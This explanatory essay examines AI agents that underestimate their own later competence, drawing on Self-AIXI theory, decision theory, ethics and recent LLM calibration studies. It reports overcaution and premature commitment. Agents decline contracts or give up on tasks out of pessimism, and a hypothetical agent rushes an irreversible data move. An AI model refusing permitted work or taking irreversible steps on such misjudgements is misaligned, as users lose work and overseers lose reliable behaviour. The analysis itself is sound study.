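This distrust is unjustified. If something forced the agent to play down once, it would lose its income from up, and a three-step plan could then reach the fourth down in a row, which earns 1. The agent would choose down, and would keep choosing it at every later step for the same reason. So the first down is worth 0.729 to the agent, but the agent values it at 0, an underestimation gap of 0.729.

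The example also violates the off-policy assumption. After an up, the best achievable value is 0.729 and the self-model's value is 0.7, a shortfall of 0.029. After a down, the best achievable value is 0.81 and the self-model's value is 0, a shortfall of 0.81. The second shortfall is about 28 times the first, but the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.11.

### Why evidence does not change the self-model

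The trapped agent learns by Bayes' rule and still keeps its false self-model. It predicts that it will play up and then does, so each step confirms the prediction. Anyone who compared its forecasts with its behaviour would find them almost perfect, because they are wrong only about what the agent would do after playing down, which it never does.

The agent's initial beliefs still have to make it this pessimistic. In AIXI and its relatives, the weight of a hypothesis depends on the length of its program, which depends on the programming language. Meulemans and colleagues design a language that gives very short codes to several differently written copies of one program, which combines the true environment with the policy "always up". Nine copies are enough for the self-model to predict up with at least 99% probability. Their codes are at most 1, 2, ..., 9 bits long, so their weights are at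 least 1/2, 1/4, ..., 1/512, which add up to 99.8%.

These copies aren't enough on their own, because when the agent imagines having played down three times, it has to discard the hypothesis that it always plays up, and the remaining 0.2% of the weight determines what it expects next. The language therefore also gives every other program a twin with a shorter code. The twin makes the same choices as the original until there have been k downs in a row, then always plays up. With nine copies in the first step, each twin's code is at least 8 bits shorter than the original's, so the twin has at least 256 times the weight. After three imagined downs, the agent still predicts up with at least 99% probability.

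The agent's hypotheses include both its real policy and the policy of always playing down. It gives each some weight and never rules out the real one, a condition theorists call a *grain of truth*. This condition guarantees that the agent will learn to predict what it sees, but in this environment it sees only the results of playing up.

The theorem proves that such a trap exists, but not that an agent with ordinary beliefs is likely to fall into one. Meulemans and colleagues chose the programming language to cause the failure. They also extend the result to agents that hold a single joint belief about themselves and their surroundings. The result rules out a general proof that self-prediction with a fixed planning depth reaches the best policy. Guaranteeing this requires restricting the agent's initial beliefs or changing how it acts.

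Planning further ahead is one such change. Relying on the self-model after k steps can reduce an action's estimated value by at most γᵏ, because no more value than that remains by then. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps extending its planning depth without limit and its calculation errors shrink to zero, its performance approaches the best possible according to its own beliefs about the world. This can take a lot of computation. In the example with R = 0.7, an agent that always predicts up would have to plan 34 steps ahead before it chose down, and there are about 17 billion possible sequences of 34 actions.

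### How random exploration frees the agent

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) instead changed how Self-AIXI acts. Their version picks a random action with a fixed probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. They proved, without using the off-policy assumption, that this agent eventually becomes nearly optimal if its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy.

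It starts from an inequality that links two measures of how badly a policy π does. The *one-step gap* d(s) is what the agent could gain by choosing its next action better and then continuing as usual:

d(s) = max Q(s, a; π) − V(s; π)

The *global gap* D(s) is what it could gain by choosing every action optimally:

D(s) = V*(s) − V(s; π)

Here V*(s) is the best achievable value, which equals the highest optimal action value, max Q*(s, a). Adding and subtracting max Q(s, a; π) gives:

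D(s) = [max Q*(s, a) − max Q(s, a; π)] + d(s)

The difference between two maximums can't exceed the largest difference for any single action. For a single action, the immediate rewards cancel, leaving γ times the global gap in the next situation. So:

D(s) ≤ d(s) + γ D(s′)

The situation s′ follows the action for which the policy's value falls furthest below the optimal value. If several situations could follow, D(s′) is an average over them. Applying the inequality again at s′, and then at each later situation, gives:

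D(s) ≤ d(s) + γ d(s′) + γ² d(s″) + …

If every one-step gap on the right is at most 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the global gap is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. An agent that can't gain much by changing any single action therefore can't gain much by changing all of them.

However, the one-step gaps have to be small along a path that the agent may never take. In the up-and-down example, this path is all downs. The policy "always up" has a one-step gap of zero at the start and after one or two downs, since one more down would earn nothing. The gap becomes positive only after three downs, when a fourth would earn 1. An agent that never plays down doesn't reach that point, so it never sees a reason to change.

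Random exploration makes the agent visit such paths. With n available actions, the agent takes each one with probability at least τ/n at every step, so any particular sequence of L actions has a probability of at least (τ/n)ᴸ. As the agent learns, its average prediction error over everything it might do shrinks to zero. A path that makes up a fixed share of that average can't keep a large error, so the agent's predictions become accurate there. It then usually picks the best next action on that path, and its one-step gap falls to about the value it loses through random moves. For Self-AIXI, this argument implies that the global gap is eventually at most about 2τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a random move on 0.5% of steps, this is 0.1.

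The guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes. With two actions and the same exploration rate, an unattractive action may have a probability of only 0.25% per step. If the agent had to take three such actions in a row to discover that a plan was good, random moves would produce the sequence about once in 64 million tries.

Exploration can also do permanent damage. In the up-and-down example, the first random down ends the income from up, which would be a disaster if a long run of downs earned nothing. The guarantee doesn't account for this loss because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. Catt and colleagues note that agents meeting the strictest versions of this standard "die with certainty", so they chose a weaker one.

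A perfect planner such as AIXI can't underestimate its own later choices, but it can still be wrong about parts of the world it never visits. Kim and Lee cite a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee an eventual gap below 1/4 in every environment. Removing the self-model therefore eliminates one reason to avoid an option, but the agent still needs to explore.

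The agent also has to do the exploring itself. Kim and Lee study a second agent, AIQI, which predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modelling the world. If AIQI learns from a record of another policy's behaviour, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if that policy made the later choices. This is another case of predictor-policy incoherence, which retraining on the agent's own behaviour can reduce.

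### Correct beliefs that sustain a bad pattern

An agent can also be stuck when its beliefs about its later behaviour are true. The forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent as a series of players, one for each moment, who all want the same total reward. Each player knows what has happened so far and has beliefs about what its successors will do. The post calls the agent "locally rational" if every player makes the best choice given its beliefs.

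The post's informal example is Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late every night to work. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he keeps working late because he doesn't believe his later selves would work hard even if they were rested.

A simple game shows how such a pattern can sustain itself. Every day, the agent chooses to earn 0, 1 or 2 points. Its policy is to take 1 point as long as it has always taken 1 point, and to take 0 forever if it has ever done anything else. With γ = 0.9, taking 1 point every day is worth 10, and taking 2 points every day would be worth 20. But under this policy, taking 2 points today would be worth only 2, because every later self would then take 0. Each day's self is therefore right to take 1 point, given what the later selves would do, and its beliefs about them are correct.

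The underestimation gap in this game is zero because the agent correctly predicts that its later selves would respond to a 2 by taking nothing, so better information about itself would not change its choice. The trapped Self-AIXI agent also predicts its actual behaviour correctly, but it is wrong about what would happen if it tried something else. If each agent had to depart from its routine once, Self-AIXI would do better than it expected, while the agent in the game would do as badly as it expected.

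A self-distrusting pattern among selves with the same goal can survive only if some later self would choose badly in a situation that doesn't normally arise. This follows from the inequality above, which implies that an agent has no global gap if it makes the best single choice in every situation, including those it never reaches. In this pattern, the bad choice is taking 0 after the agent has taken 2 points once. The next day's self would do better to take 2, since its successors will take 0 whatever it does.

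The post itself questions whether the later selves would carry out their "threat of eternal punishment". It suggests that they might if the agent's identity were built on distrust of itself, and notes that people sometimes keep punishing when it no longer benefits them. This is plausible for a person with a fixed habit, but less so for an agent that reconsiders its choices at every step, because it would abandon the punishment as soon as it had to carry it out.

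The pattern can arise without such a mistake when the selves have different goals. The post describes the psychologist George Ainslie's view of willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves. The person's predictions about themselves hold the bargain together, and these predictions tend to come true. Someone who has resisted temptation before can expect to resist it again, which gives them a reason to resist now. Someone who has often given in expects to give in again, so they don't commit to anything difficult.

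### What the agent has to learn from its attempts

Economists who study self-control also find that people learn what they can resist by trying to resist it. *Learning Self-Control* (S. Nageeb Ali, 2011) models a person who is unsure how strong their temptations are and decides how tightly to restrict their own later choices. Ali proves that even a rational learner may never fully know themselves. A person who always removes a temptation in advance gets no evidence about whether they could have resisted it, so an exaggerated fear of giving in can last. Ali also identifies when learning does lead to full self-knowledge, and applies these conditions to a person tempted to spend instead of save.

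An attempt can correct an agent's pessimism only if the result depends on the skill it underestimates. Suppose the software agent would complete 70% of its rewrites with full effort, but with little effort it would complete only 10%, however skilled it was. If it expects to fail and so makes little effort, its 90% failure rate will appear to confirm its low opinion of itself, although a highly skilled agent making as little effort would have failed just as often. To learn from these results, the agent has to take its effort into account, and even then it learns only that it usually fails when it makes little effort.

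The agent also has to attribute its successes to its own ability. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack study people who are certain of a wrong estimate of their own ability. These people attribute unexpectedly good or bad results to outside conditions. An underconfident person who does better than expected therefore concludes that conditions are favourable and never revises the estimate of their ability.

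Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack prove that this mistake limits itself in underconfident people, whereas in overconfident people it can keep making things worse. A small example shows why. Let output be:

ability + conditions − 0.2 × (action − conditions)²

The best action is the one that matches the conditions. A person who underrates their ability by 1 at first gets better results than expected, so they raise their estimate of the conditions and adjust their action to match. The action is now too high, which lowers output and offsets part of the unexpected gain. They stop adjusting when their estimate of the conditions is about 0.85 too high, which reduces output by 0.15. A person who overrates their ability by 1 gets worse results than expected and lowers their estimate of the conditions. Their mistaken action then reduces output further, which makes conditions seem even worse. They stop only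 when their estimate is about 1.38 too low, and they lose 0.38 of output.

The underconfident person in this example does fairly well without correcting the original mistake, because the two errors partly cancel. But this person has to act in every period. Someone who can decline to act may never get the surprising results that start the adjustment.

An agent can still learn the truth without exploring on purpose if its safe option is sometimes poor. Suppose the workaround is worth only 2 points on one job in ten. The software agent values a rewrite at 3 points, so it attempts one on those jobs. Its estimated success rate would stay above 20%, the lower of the two rates it considers possible, even after many failures, so it would always value a rewrite at more than 2 points and keep trying. Over enough of these jobs, it would learn that its true rate is 70% and start choosing rewrites on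 the other jobs too. If the workaround were always worth 4 points, an agent with the same beliefs would never learn this.

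## Does distrust of one's future self always lead to caution?

No, it can also make an agent rush. An agent that distrusts its future self prefers options whose payoffs depend little on what it does later. That is often the safe option, as it was with the workaround, but it can also be a large, irreversible step taken today, because such a step leaves nothing for the later self to decide.

### Committing too early

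Suppose the software agent has to move its users' data into one of two new databases and can't reverse the move. The right database is worth 1 point and the wrong one nothing. On today's evidence, database A has a 60% chance of being the right one, so moving to A now is worth 0.6. The agent could instead run tests for a week, which would reduce its score by 0.1 points, and then choose. It would pick the right database 90% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the agent expects to pick the right one only 55% of the time, so it values waiting at 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 and moves the data immediately.

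The underestimation gap is 0.35 for waiting and zero for moving now, and the agent loses 0.2 points. It would have waited if it had expected to choose correctly more than 70% of the time.

Now suppose the agent can also keep the old database, which is worth 0.65 for certain. If it underestimates its future competence as much as before, it now keeps the old database. Both this choice and the earlier one are cautious in that they rely less on later behaviour, but an observer would call the earlier one reckless and this one timid. Which mistake the agent makes depends on whether the best option that needs no later skill is a final step or a safe one. A language model that misjudges how much space it has left may hurry for a similar reason.

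### What is information worth to an agent that distrusts itself?

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information is always worth having before a decision, or at least does no harm, if the agent will use it well. Let U(a | e) be the expected payoff of action a after the agent has seen evidence e. Then:

E[ max U(a | e) ] ≥ max E[ U(a | e) ]

Each "max" picks the best action, and E averages over the evidence the agent might see. The agent sees the evidence before choosing on the left side, and chooses before seeing it on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because whatever the evidence turns out to be, the best action after seeing it is at least as good as the action that looks best today.

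Suppose the week of testing produces a single result, which points to the right database 90% of the time. A result favouring A raises the chance that A is right from 60% to 93%, and a result favouring B lowers it to 14%. An agent that follows the result is right 90% of the time instead of 60%, so the information is worth 0.3 points before subtracting what is lost by waiting.

Good's theorem assumes that the later self will draw the right conclusion and act on it, which the distrustful agent doubts. Its doubt is extreme, because its later self could be right 60% of the time by ignoring the test and choosing A. To be right only 55% of the time, the later self would have to misread the result in about 44% of cases and also fail to realize that it should ignore the result. An agent with this opinion of itself would refuse even a free test, and would give up as much as 0.05 points to avoid seeing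 the result.

Milder distrust can have the same effect. An agent that expects to learn nothing from the test values waiting at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it also moves the data now. An agent that expects to be right 65% of the time does the same, because the benefit it expects from the test is smaller than the 0.1 it would lose by waiting.

How much does an agent have to trust its later self before it should leave decisions to it? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, give an exact answer for any "expert", which could be another person or the agent's own later opinions. They say that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather have the expert's opinions settle it than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called *total trust*. For any quantity X and any number t:

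E_now(X | E_later(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

In words, if you learned that the expert's estimate of X was at least t, your own estimate would also be at least t.

The distrustful agent fails this condition. If it reads the test as favouring B, its later self will be 86% confident in B. But if the agent learned today that its later self would be this confident, it would put the chance that B is right at only 45%, because it thinks its later self may have misread the test.

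An agent can have total trust in a later self that is unsure of its own judgement. Under an older principle, Reflection, you should adopt any opinion you learn the expert holds. Dorst and colleagues point out that this principle fails when the expert is unsure whether its own opinions are the right ones to trust. In one of their examples, you are undecided between two possibilities. The expert will be 90% confident in the first if the first is true, and 80% confident in the second if the second is true. Reflection fails here, but you should still let the expert decide, because its opinions will be closer to the truth than yours in both cases.

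An agent without total trust can be led into a certain loss. Suppose someone offers the software agent a contract today that pays what database A earns, minus what its later self's choice earns, minus a fee of 0.01. The agent expects A to earn 0.6 and its later choice to earn 0.55, so it values the contract at 0.04 and accepts. A week later, it is offered the reverse contract without a fee. By then the agent has made its choice and thinks it at least as good as A, so it accepts again. The two contracts cancel except for the fee, so the agent loses 0.01 whichever database is right, because its earlier and later selves disagreed. Dorst and colleagues prove that such a pair of offers exists for any agent that wouldn't leave every decision to its later opinions.

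An agent rarely needs to trust its later self with every possible decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when a person should hand decisions to an AI system, and show that handing over one kind of decision takes much less trust than handing over all of them. In their example, someone who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price they don't yet know. A forecaster says 60% whenever it is certain to rain and 40% whenever it is certain to stay dry. Letting the forecaster decide is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better at prices between 0.4 and 0.6. But at a price of 0.9, the forecaster turns down the bet even when it is sure to win, because it puts the chance of rain at only 60%.

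A badly underconfident forecaster can still be worth consulting, and so can an agent's later self. An agent may correctly expect to hesitate next week and pass up some good options, yet still do better by waiting for more evidence.

### People who foresee their own weakness

Economists have studied early commitment in people who know they are impatient. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the hypothetical example of someone with a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person is *present-biased*, meaning that at any moment they count everything in the future at half its value.

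A naive person skips the first two films because they expect to wait for the last one. On the third Saturday they give in, since 8 now looks better than half of 13. A sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would compare 5 with half of 8 and give in then. On the first Saturday, they therefore compare 3 with half of 5 and see the first film. Because they foresee their weakness, they end up with 5 points fewer than the naive person.

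This person's forecast is correct, so there is no underestimation gap. A false forecast would not have the same effect in this example. Someone who weighed all the Saturdays equally, but wrongly expected to become impatient, would compare 3 with 5 and wait. They would wait again the next two weeks, because the next film is always better, and would end up seeing the best one. Expecting a poor later choice causes haste only if the agent prefers acting now to that choice.

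Another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples meets this condition. A person has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss whatever sport is on television at the time.

| Day | Benefit of the paper | Cost of missing the sport | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Saturday | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Sunday | 18 | 13 | 5 |

Saturday is the best day to write the paper, but when Saturday came, a present-biased person would put it off until Sunday. They would count Saturday's cost in full and its benefit at half, which gives 9 − 8 = 1, while waiting until Sunday would be worth half of 5, or 2.5. A sophisticated person foresees this and writes the paper on Friday. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "preemptive overcontrol", because the person acts earlier than someone with no bias would.

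A false forecast is enough to cause haste here. A person with no present bias who wrongly expected to put the paper off until Sunday would compare 9 with 5 and write it on Friday. If they had waited, they would have written it on Saturday, so the mistake leaves them 1 point worse off. If the forecast had been true, writing on Friday would have left them 4 points better off.

An impatient person whose forecast is accurate can lose far more by committing early. Kleinberg and colleagues found exponential losses when each reward in a series is slightly less than b times the one before, where b is how heavily the agent overweights the present. Each self would rather take its own reward than leave the next self to take the next one, so the agent takes the first. If b is 2 and each reward is 1.9 times the last, an agent that could have waited ten steps takes 1 instead of about 613.

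The problem disappears if the agent can rule out one option, stopping just before the last reward. The self at that point then has to go on and take the last reward. The self before it also waits, because the last reward is 3.61 times as large as its own. Every earlier self waits too, so the agent collects the full 613.

Foresight can also make an agent refuse a task because the reward has gone up. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, the agent counts present costs double. The first part of a task costs 3, and the second part costs 3 if the agent does it promptly or 5 if it does it late. With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would never do the second part late, because that would feel like a cost of 10. It expects to do it promptly, so the whole task seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9 today, and it starts. With a reward of 10, the agent knows it would be willing to do the second part late,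 so it would put it off. The whole task now seems to cost 6 + 5 = 11, and the agent doesn't start. With a reward of 11, it does start.

Whether such an agent refuses or commits may depend on which commitments are available. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) describes someone deciding whether to join a health club to take one yoga class. The class takes effort worth 10 and brings a benefit of 19. A basic membership costs 1 now and 2 at the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4 now and nothing later. The basic membership is better value, with a net benefit of 6 instead of 5.

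A present-biased person who counts immediate costs double will decide, when the day comes, that the class isn't worth attending, whichever membership they have. If they foresee this, they don't join. But if they also hate wasting money they have already spent, and foresee that too, they buy the deluxe membership, because they will attend the class if they have paid 4 but not if they have paid only 1.

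If the person would have attended anyway, both decisions are mistakes, but buying the deluxe membership wastes 1 point, while staying away wastes 6. An unnecessary commitment does little harm when it secures what the agent would have done without it. The database move does more harm because it prevents the agent from using the test results.

### What should an agent do, given its forecast?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a forecast of your own free choices should affect what you ought to do at all. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and comments, the student gets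 a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks somebody else and gets a second-rate one. If she agrees but doesn't comment, the student gets no offer. The professor could comment on the paper, but if she agreed to, she wouldn't.

*Possibilism* is the view that you ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to you over the rest of your life. The professor could agree and then write the comments, so a possibilist would conclude that she ought to agree. *Actualism* is the view that you ought to do whatever would lead to the best result, given how you would behave afterwards. An actualist would conclude that she ought to decline, because she wouldn't write the comments.

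Now suppose that her forecast is wrong, and she would write the comments if she agreed. What each view advises then depends on whether it goes by the facts or by what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these objective and subjective obligations, and notes that the debate usually concerns the objective kind. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, the results are:

| View | She would not write the comments | She would, but believes she wouldn't |
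|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | agree (0) | agree (10) |
| Actualism, going by the facts | decline (6) | agree (10) |
| Actualism, going by her beliefs | decline (6) | decline (6) |

Going by the facts gives the best result in both cases, but she can't do that without knowing them. In practice, she can either ignore her forecast, which loses her 6 points if it is right, or act on it, which loses her 4 if it is wrong. She could also go by her evidence instead of her beliefs, which helps if she has overlooked a record of keeping such promises but not if she has always declined.

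Possibilism seems immune to self-doubt because it bases what an agent should do on what the agent could do, even if the agent wouldn't do it. This works for the professor, whose problem is her will. But an agent that underestimates its skill is wrong about what it could do, so it would misapply possibilism too. The software agent would conclude that reading its test results correctly isn't among its options.

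Distrust of one's future self can also lead to haste. Suppose the professor in the example could quickly write mediocre comments tonight instead of declining, and that these would get the student the second-rate offer. An actualist who expects her to neglect the paper later will tell her to write the comments tonight.

Another objection is that acting on such a forecast avoids responsibility. White discusses a version by Berislav Marušić, who calls acting this way "epistemic evasion". According to Marušić, if it is up to you whether you do something, you should decide by weighing the reasons for doing it, not by looking at evidence of what you will probably do. On this view, the professor should decide to write the comments and therefore agree. Possibilism leads to the same choice, and if the professor's forecast was right, the student ends up with no offer at all.

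White replies that you can predict your behaviour without denying responsibility for it. The professor can admit that next week it will be up to her whether she writes the comments, and that no decision she makes today will settle it. She can also take the forecast seriously without giving up whenever success is unlikely. On a view White takes from Jackson, the professor should weigh each outcome by its probability. With the values above, she should agree if her chance of following through is more than 60%. For a more important goal, the threshold could be much lower. White imagines a criminal outside a police station who may be right to go in, even though he will probably walk out again without confessing.

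White thinks this calculation sometimes permits too much, and one of the examples involves haste. A friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is sure he will eventually let it slip, so he tells others now, while it will make him popular. If his forecast is wrong, he has betrayed his friend needlessly, but White thinks he acts badly even if the forecast is right.

To rule this out, White divides the reasons for settling for second best into two kinds. Some also count against the ideal course of action but are outweighed by the reasons for it. White argues that these can't justify the second-best choice. Pierre's wish to be popular is one example, because it is a reason against keeping the secret at all. Reasons that are compatible with the ideal course can justify settling for second best. The professor may decline in order to protect the student from ending up with no offer, since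 agreeing and writing the comments would protect the student too.

White's rule is about voluntary conduct, but applying it to skill changes some of the software agent's choices. One reason to move the data now is to avoid the 0.1-point penalty for waiting. The rule excludes this reason because the benefit of waiting and choosing well would outweigh the penalty. An agent that expects to be right 65% of the time then compares 0.65 with 0.6 and waits, although it would move at once under the ordinary calculation. An agent that expects to be right 55% of the time still moves immediately. The rule therefore corrects only mild self-doubt, and if the 65% forecast is accurate, an agent that follows the rule loses 0.05 points on average.

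A forecast can also become true because the agent prepares for it. White describes Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. Having the pack in the house makes a relapse more likely. White is unsure whether this calls for another rule, since the ordinary calculation may already favor throwing the pack away once Patty counts its effect on her chances of relapsing. The software agent would make the same mistake if it expected to misread its test results and so didn't record them properly.

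## Do language-model agents underestimate themselves?

Language-model agents mostly do not underestimate themselves. When researchers ask recent models how likely they are to complete a task, their estimates are usually well above their real success rate. They do underestimate themselves in narrower ways. They often overestimate how long work will take, they use outside tools for questions they can already answer, and some have given up on tasks because they expected to run out of space. Only some of these cases concern future competence, and researchers have seldom checked whether the low estimate caused the behaviour.

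### Most models expect to succeed more often than they do

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before attempting it. The models tried the problems in separate runs. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, even though the prompt warned that failing after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake". Most models gave higher estimates for the problems they could solve. More capable models were not generally better at judging themselves, although each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the last.

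Each of these problems takes a single answer, so the forecasts are about present skill. To test forecasts about longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models fix bugs in real software projects, using up to 70 tool calls (requests to run a command or program) per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. Models that reasoned before acting made no better forecasts than the others.

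Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models choose better after failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. The model could solve half of the contracts, so accepting everything and refusing everything both earned nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. The model saw the result of every contract it accepted. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn much more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. On the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of success was still above 50%.

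Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, although its forecasts had fallen only a little. Someone who saw only its growing number of refusals might conclude that it had begun to underestimate itself, but its forecasts were still too high. Barkan and colleagues attribute the refusals to risk aversion. For each level of profit w, they found the forecast p at which a model switched from refusing to accepting. At that point the two choices should be equally good, so:

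p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Let u(w) be how much the model values having w dollars, with u(0) set to 0 and u(1) set to 1. Suppose a model with no profit accepts only when its forecast is above 70%. Then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so the model weighs losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse by this measure, and these thresholds correctly predicted most of its decisions.

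The models' choices are therefore consistent with risk aversion and their own inflated forecasts. Two details of the prompt may exaggerate this result. The models had to write their forecast and decision on the same line, which makes the two more likely to agree. The prompt also told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so some of the apparent risk aversion may come from following that instruction. Barkan and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning in this experiment and in the one with single Python problems.

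### Confidence during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks, most of which required changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy read the record and estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average estimates at three points during the work and after it was finished.

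| Model | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

When the work was three quarters done, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 10 points below its actual success rate. This underestimated its later competence, but the estimates barely distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, staying within 5 points of each other for the two groups. If finishing were worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 20%, an agent that acted on the average estimate would have quit with a quarter of the work left. In the experiment, the copy doing the work never saw the estimate, so the estimate could not affect its decisions.

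Barkan and colleagues had found the opposite in Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence rose as they worked. The working model judged itself in their experiment, whereas in this one a fresh copy read the unfinished work and was prompted to look for signs of confusion. The use of a fresh copy, the prompt, or the harder tasks could explain the fall in confidence.

Kaddour and colleagues also found that the wording of the question affects the estimate. Asking a model to look for bugs in the finished work before judging it cut overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimate fell by 11 points on successful runs and 12 on failed ones, so the model became no better at telling them apart. A uniform cut like this helps an overconfident model but would make a well-calibrated one underestimate itself.

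Models that are overconfident on average may also underestimate themselves on particular tasks. Across all the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected, 11% of those for successful runs were below 30%, while 62% of those for failed runs were at least 70%. However, a success after a low forecast doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, because an agent that correctly gives itself a 20% chance will still succeed one time in five. It takes many attempts at a single task to find out whether a forecast for it is too low.

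*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success at tasks done by typing commands into a terminal, based only on the task description. Each task was attempted 32 times. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest models with downloadable weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The table shows results for two sets of tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

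| Model | TBLite: success rate | Forecast too high by | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. In one of the few individual cases that Suvarna and colleagues describe, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of solving a task that it solved in one of 32 attempts, or about 3%. It later rated 31 of those attempts as successes.

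Whether a forecast is too high also depends on whether the agent can retry and how its final attempt is chosen. Qwen3.5-9B predicted that it would solve about 80% of the TBLite tasks. With 32 attempts at each task and a perfect judge choosing among them, it would solve 85%, so its forecast would be slightly low. When it chose among the attempts itself, it solved only 54%. Retrying would therefore make its forecast accurate only if something other than the model could recognize the successful attempts.

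### Agents in simulated homes

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models that take images as well as text, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model controlled an agent in a simulated home and attempted 100 tasks, such as washing its face and then eating some bread. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the agent drop what it was holding, and the model had to detect this from what it saw next.

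Before starting, the models generally forecast that they would complete nearly everything. Their forecasts moved towards the real result as they worked, but were still too high at the end. The models changed their forecasts from one report to the next only 12.5% of the time. About 91% of the unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

The models' estimates of their progress became less accurate over time, and late in the tasks they were 10.6 to 22.0 points too high. In one case, a model saw that the agent's hand was empty and concluded that the agent had eaten the bread, which was lying on the floor. An agent that overestimates its progress may stop early, as one that underestimates itself might, but it stops because it thinks the job is done.

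When several models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reported that an action had changed nothing, they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. This underconfidence concerned their observation of the present, not their later competence, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether it affected the models' choices.

### Could stronger models err the other way?

Low success rates leave little room for underestimation. If a model succeeds 22% of the time, its forecast can be at most 22 points too low but up to 78 points too high. Task difficulty doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, since GLM-5.2 still overestimated its success rate by 13 points on tasks that it solved 73% of the time.

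A stronger model with similar forecasts could underestimate itself. GLM-5.2 predicted that it would solve about 77% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to Suvarna and colleagues, the best systems on the benchmark's leaderboard solve 87.4%, so the same forecast from one of those systems would be about 10 percentage points too low. They did not measure those systems' forecasts.

Language models might underestimate themselves because they learn about AI from text written before they existed, much of it about weaker systems, and could attribute those systems' limitations to themselves. This is only a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied the text about AI in a model's training data. The experiments found overconfidence, which suggests that, if this effect exists, something stronger outweighs it in forecasts of success. Forecasts of working time are a closer parallel, because training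 text contains many examples of how long people take.

### Models expect to work more slowly than they do

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed their work. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated the time, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their forecasts had no significant correlation with how long the tasks took.

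The models also could not reliably tell which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5 chose correctly on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task that seemed harder finished sooner. Garikaparthi found that forecasts for six longer jobs, such as building a web page and debugging a program, were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

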